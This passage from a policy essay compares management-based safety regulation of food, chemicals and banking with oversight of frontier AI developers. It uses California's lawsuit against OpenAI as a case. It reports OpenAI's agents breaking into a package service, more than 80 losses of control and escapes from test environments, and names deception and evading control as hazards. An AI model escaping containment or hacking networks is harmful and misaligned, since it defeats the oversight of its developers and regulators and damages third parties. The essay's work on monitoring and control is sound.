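The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

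A judge could order something like demonstrated oversight, but only for one company, after the harm, and only if the state proves its case. The state is also short of evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The break-in was far less serious than that, but the state still learned about the weakness from an attack.

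A duty that covered testing as well as products might have revealed part of the problem earlier. An inspector could have had a harmless program leave the test environment and timed how long OpenAI took to notice. Testers who attacked the package service might also have found its flaw, though they could easily have missed it, since nobody had found it before.

### Five differences between the industries

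AI has fewer of the advantages that helped management rules succeed for food and chemicals, or that helped researchers find out whether the rules worked.

| | Food | Chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Are the hazards known in advance?** | Mostly | Mostly, though plants can combine them in unexpected ways | The broad kinds are known, but often not how they will arise |
| **Is there frequent data on outcomes?** | Yes, on contamination and illness | Yes for leaks and injuries, no for major explosions | Many small incidents, mostly unpublished, and no catastrophes |
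| **Can people contain the harm?** | Usually, with a recall | Usually, to the plant and its surroundings | Often for a model on the company's servers, but not for copies outside its control |
| **Can the regulator judge the plan?** | Yes, from established science | Largely, with specialist inspectors | Only in part |
| **Are there enough firms to compare?** | Thousands | Thousands | About five of the largest |

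The hazards of AI are better known than people often assume. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both name the dangers that worry legislators most, including help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, and models that evade control. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade before its own agents carried one out. But AI developers lack the second half of a food-safety plan, proven controls for the hazards it identifies. A juice maker can look up the temperature that kills *E. coli*, while a developer that identifies deception as a hazard has no treatment with a known success rate.

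The amount of data on outcomes depends largely on which events developers must report. Suppose that AI developers together recorded 80 escapes from test environments in a year, and a new rule halved the true rate. A count of 80 typically varies by chance by about 9 (its square root) in either direction, so a fall to 40 would be hard to attribute to chance. Now suppose developers had to report only escapes that injured someone, and these happened once every two years. Officials would expect two or three in the five years before the rule and one or two in the five years after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

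The narrow definitions in the state laws therefore exclude most of the information that officials could learn from. But officials would have to interpret counts of escapes carefully. If developers ran twice as many tests, the number of escapes could stay the same while each test became safer, so companies would also have to report the number and length of their tests. Some companies would record more escapes just because they looked harder for them.

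Containment matters because the older industries improved partly by learning from mistakes. A juice company can withdraw a bad batch within days and then correct its plan. Chemical accidents can be much worse, but even at Bhopal the gas harmed people within a limited area. A developer can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall one that it has published or that someone has stolen, and an agent that breaks into other networks may do damage where its developer isn't watching. A record of improvement after mistakes is therefore weak evidence for relying on management plans when a first mistake could be irreversible.

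Whether a management rule works probably depends most on officials' ability to judge a plan. In the RAND study of Californian workplaces, injuries fell only after inspectors had cited more than a missing document. An inspector with moderate training can ask workers whether anyone taught them to use a saw. To look beyond an AI developer's framework, an official needs to understand how a monitoring system fails, and experts still disagree about how that happens. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time employee of New York's new AI oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

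The shortage of firms mainly limits what researchers can learn. Bennear estimated the effect of planning laws by comparing about 31,000 manufacturing plants. If only five companies train the most advanced models and a rule covers two of them, those two would improve more than the other three one time in ten even if the rule had no effect, because there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five. With 20 similar companies, half of them covered, all ten covered companies would improve more than the rest by chance less than once in 180,000 times.

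A rule can work even if no one can prove it this way. Researchers could also run comparisons inside a company, for instance by randomly assigning teams to one of two monitoring methods. That would show which method catches more faults, but not whether the law made the company take monitoring seriously.

Advanced AI resembles chemicals more than food on most of these points, especially in having both frequent small incidents and rare disasters. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because nobody has managed to isolate the effect of the chemical accident rules. The clearest success comes from juice, where the hazards were familiar and laboratories could measure whether the treatment worked.

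### Banks that measured their own risk

Neither food nor chemicals has much to say about expert firms that prove their own safety with complicated models. Banking does. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that the shareholders bear the losses if borrowers fail to repay. Under the simplest version of the international rules, the amount is:

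required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

A bank that lends €1 million needs €80,000 of capital at a risk weight of 100%, or €40,000 at a weight of 50%. Regulators once set the weights with fairly crude categories. From 2007, banks in Germany could instead estimate borrowers' chances of default with their own statistical models, after the supervisor had approved the models. The argument, much like the third premise, was that banks knew their borrowers better than any official did, so their estimates should match capital to risk more closely.

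Capital is expensive, so a bank also saved money whenever its model made a loan look safer. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual German loans to examine what banks did with this freedom. Banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under a bank's own models with loans still under the older method. They could also compare each model's predictions with the defaults that followed.

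An earlier draft, also called *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that the banks' default estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a model predicted 10 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, 15 to 20 would actually default. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money than the others. Yet they carried lower risk weights, so banks held less capital against the riskier loans.

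Honest mistakes could explain some of this, particularly as the financial crisis began soon after the change, but the crisis affected loans under both methods. Behn and colleagues also found that banks underreported more when they had more to gain from it, which is hard to explain as bad luck. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, so their lending staff seem to have recognised the risk missing from the official figures. Banks did not move their loans in random order, so the exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

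This evidence is worrying for demonstrated oversight, because bank supervisors had most of what its supporters want. Banks carried the burden of proof, and officials could reject a model before a bank used it. Defaults are also easy to count, so supervisors could check predictions against results within a few years. An AI regulator would have to judge claims about rare events with much less data.

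The banking result applies more to safety claims that rest on an AI developer's own estimates, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control, than to claims that are easier to test, such as that its staff can halt an agent within a minute. A bank's model produced a number that directly determined the bank's costs, and small changes to thousands of estimates were hard to notice.

Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) point to leverage ratios, which require a minimum amount of capital for a bank's total lending, however safe the bank considers it. International rules agreed in 2017 also limit how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models, with a floor of 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If the standard method requires €80 million, the bank's own models can reduce this only to €58 million.

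A law on AI could use the same combination. Developers would make their own case for how well their oversight works, but some minimum precautions would apply regardless. For example, a law could forbid any network route to the internet while a company tests a model's hacking ability with the model's filters off. This rule prescribes a technique, so it will go out of date, and it would make some tests less realistic. But it doesn't depend on an official being able to find the error in a long argument written by people who know more.

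### How a regulator could make up for the differences

A regulator can inspect each company more closely when it oversees only a few. At the rate California's safety agency inspects workplaces, the average workplace would wait at least 70 years for an inspection. An agency with 100 inspectors could assign 20 to each of five frontier developers. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors permanently at each power plant, where they can enter a control room without an appointment. An AI inspector with similar access could read alerts as they arrive and see whether anyone responds.

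People who work inside a company for years may also come to share its view of what is normal. The nuclear regulator deals with this partly by moving its inspectors between plants. Behn and colleagues' review reports that banks had less freedom to bend their models when their supervisors were more distant. A regulator therefore needs to be close to the evidence but distant from the company. For example, one team could collect the evidence and another, which never works at the company, could decide what it proves.

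Incident reports could supply some of the missing data. California must publish a yearly summary of them from January 2027, and New York from 2028. The summaries will leave out the companies' names, and the reports are exempt from public records laws. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. There is demand for such sharing, as several states' attorneys general jointly asked OpenAI for information after the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

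These reports will contain little if companies have to report only disasters. New York's office may be able to correct this, since the RAISE Act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that help safety. It could ask companies to report every escape from a test environment, including those that did no harm.

Companies will also report less if each report can become evidence against them. OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, and the state then included that number in its lawsuit, which other developers have presumably noticed. American aviation handles this problem by having pilots report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and by waiving some penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. An AI law could similarly protect companies that promptly report harmless escapes, while keeping full penalties for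 concealment and for incidents that hurt people. However, the state would sometimes have to let a careless company go unpunished.

The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. Outside evaluators employ some of the experts that a government office can't easily hire, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show that they can find weaknesses that officials would miss. But evaluators without legal powers see only what the developer agrees to show them. A law would have to give them a right of access, and let the regulator assign them and charge developers for the work.

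New York's funding method is safer than letting a company hire its own evaluator, which the company can stop hiring. The companies pay for the office that supervises them, but they owe the money by law, in shares that the department sets, so a company can't withhold payment because it dislikes a decision.

It is more dangerous for a regulator to depend on a company's knowledge than on its money. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing had made a piece of flight-control software more powerful during development, and the officials responsible did not fully understand the change. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The agency had decades of experience, its own engineers and the power to refuse approval, but these did not help because it had not recognised the danger.

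An AI regulator would start with much less knowledge and might rely more on the companies it regulates. It would hire many of its specialists from them, and some would hope to return to better-paid jobs there. It would probably also use the companies' own models to read the huge volume of logs. Waiting periods before officials can join a company they supervised would help reduce the influence of those job prospects, but would make recruitment harder. Using a different developer's models to read a company's logs would help reduce the regulator's reliance on that company.

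A legislature could check for this dependence by requiring the regulator's staff to design and run a yearly test of each developer's oversight without the developer's advice. The test could be an escape drill that the developer doesn't know about until it is over. If the staff can't do this, they are in no position to reject a developer's evidence, even if the law allows them to.
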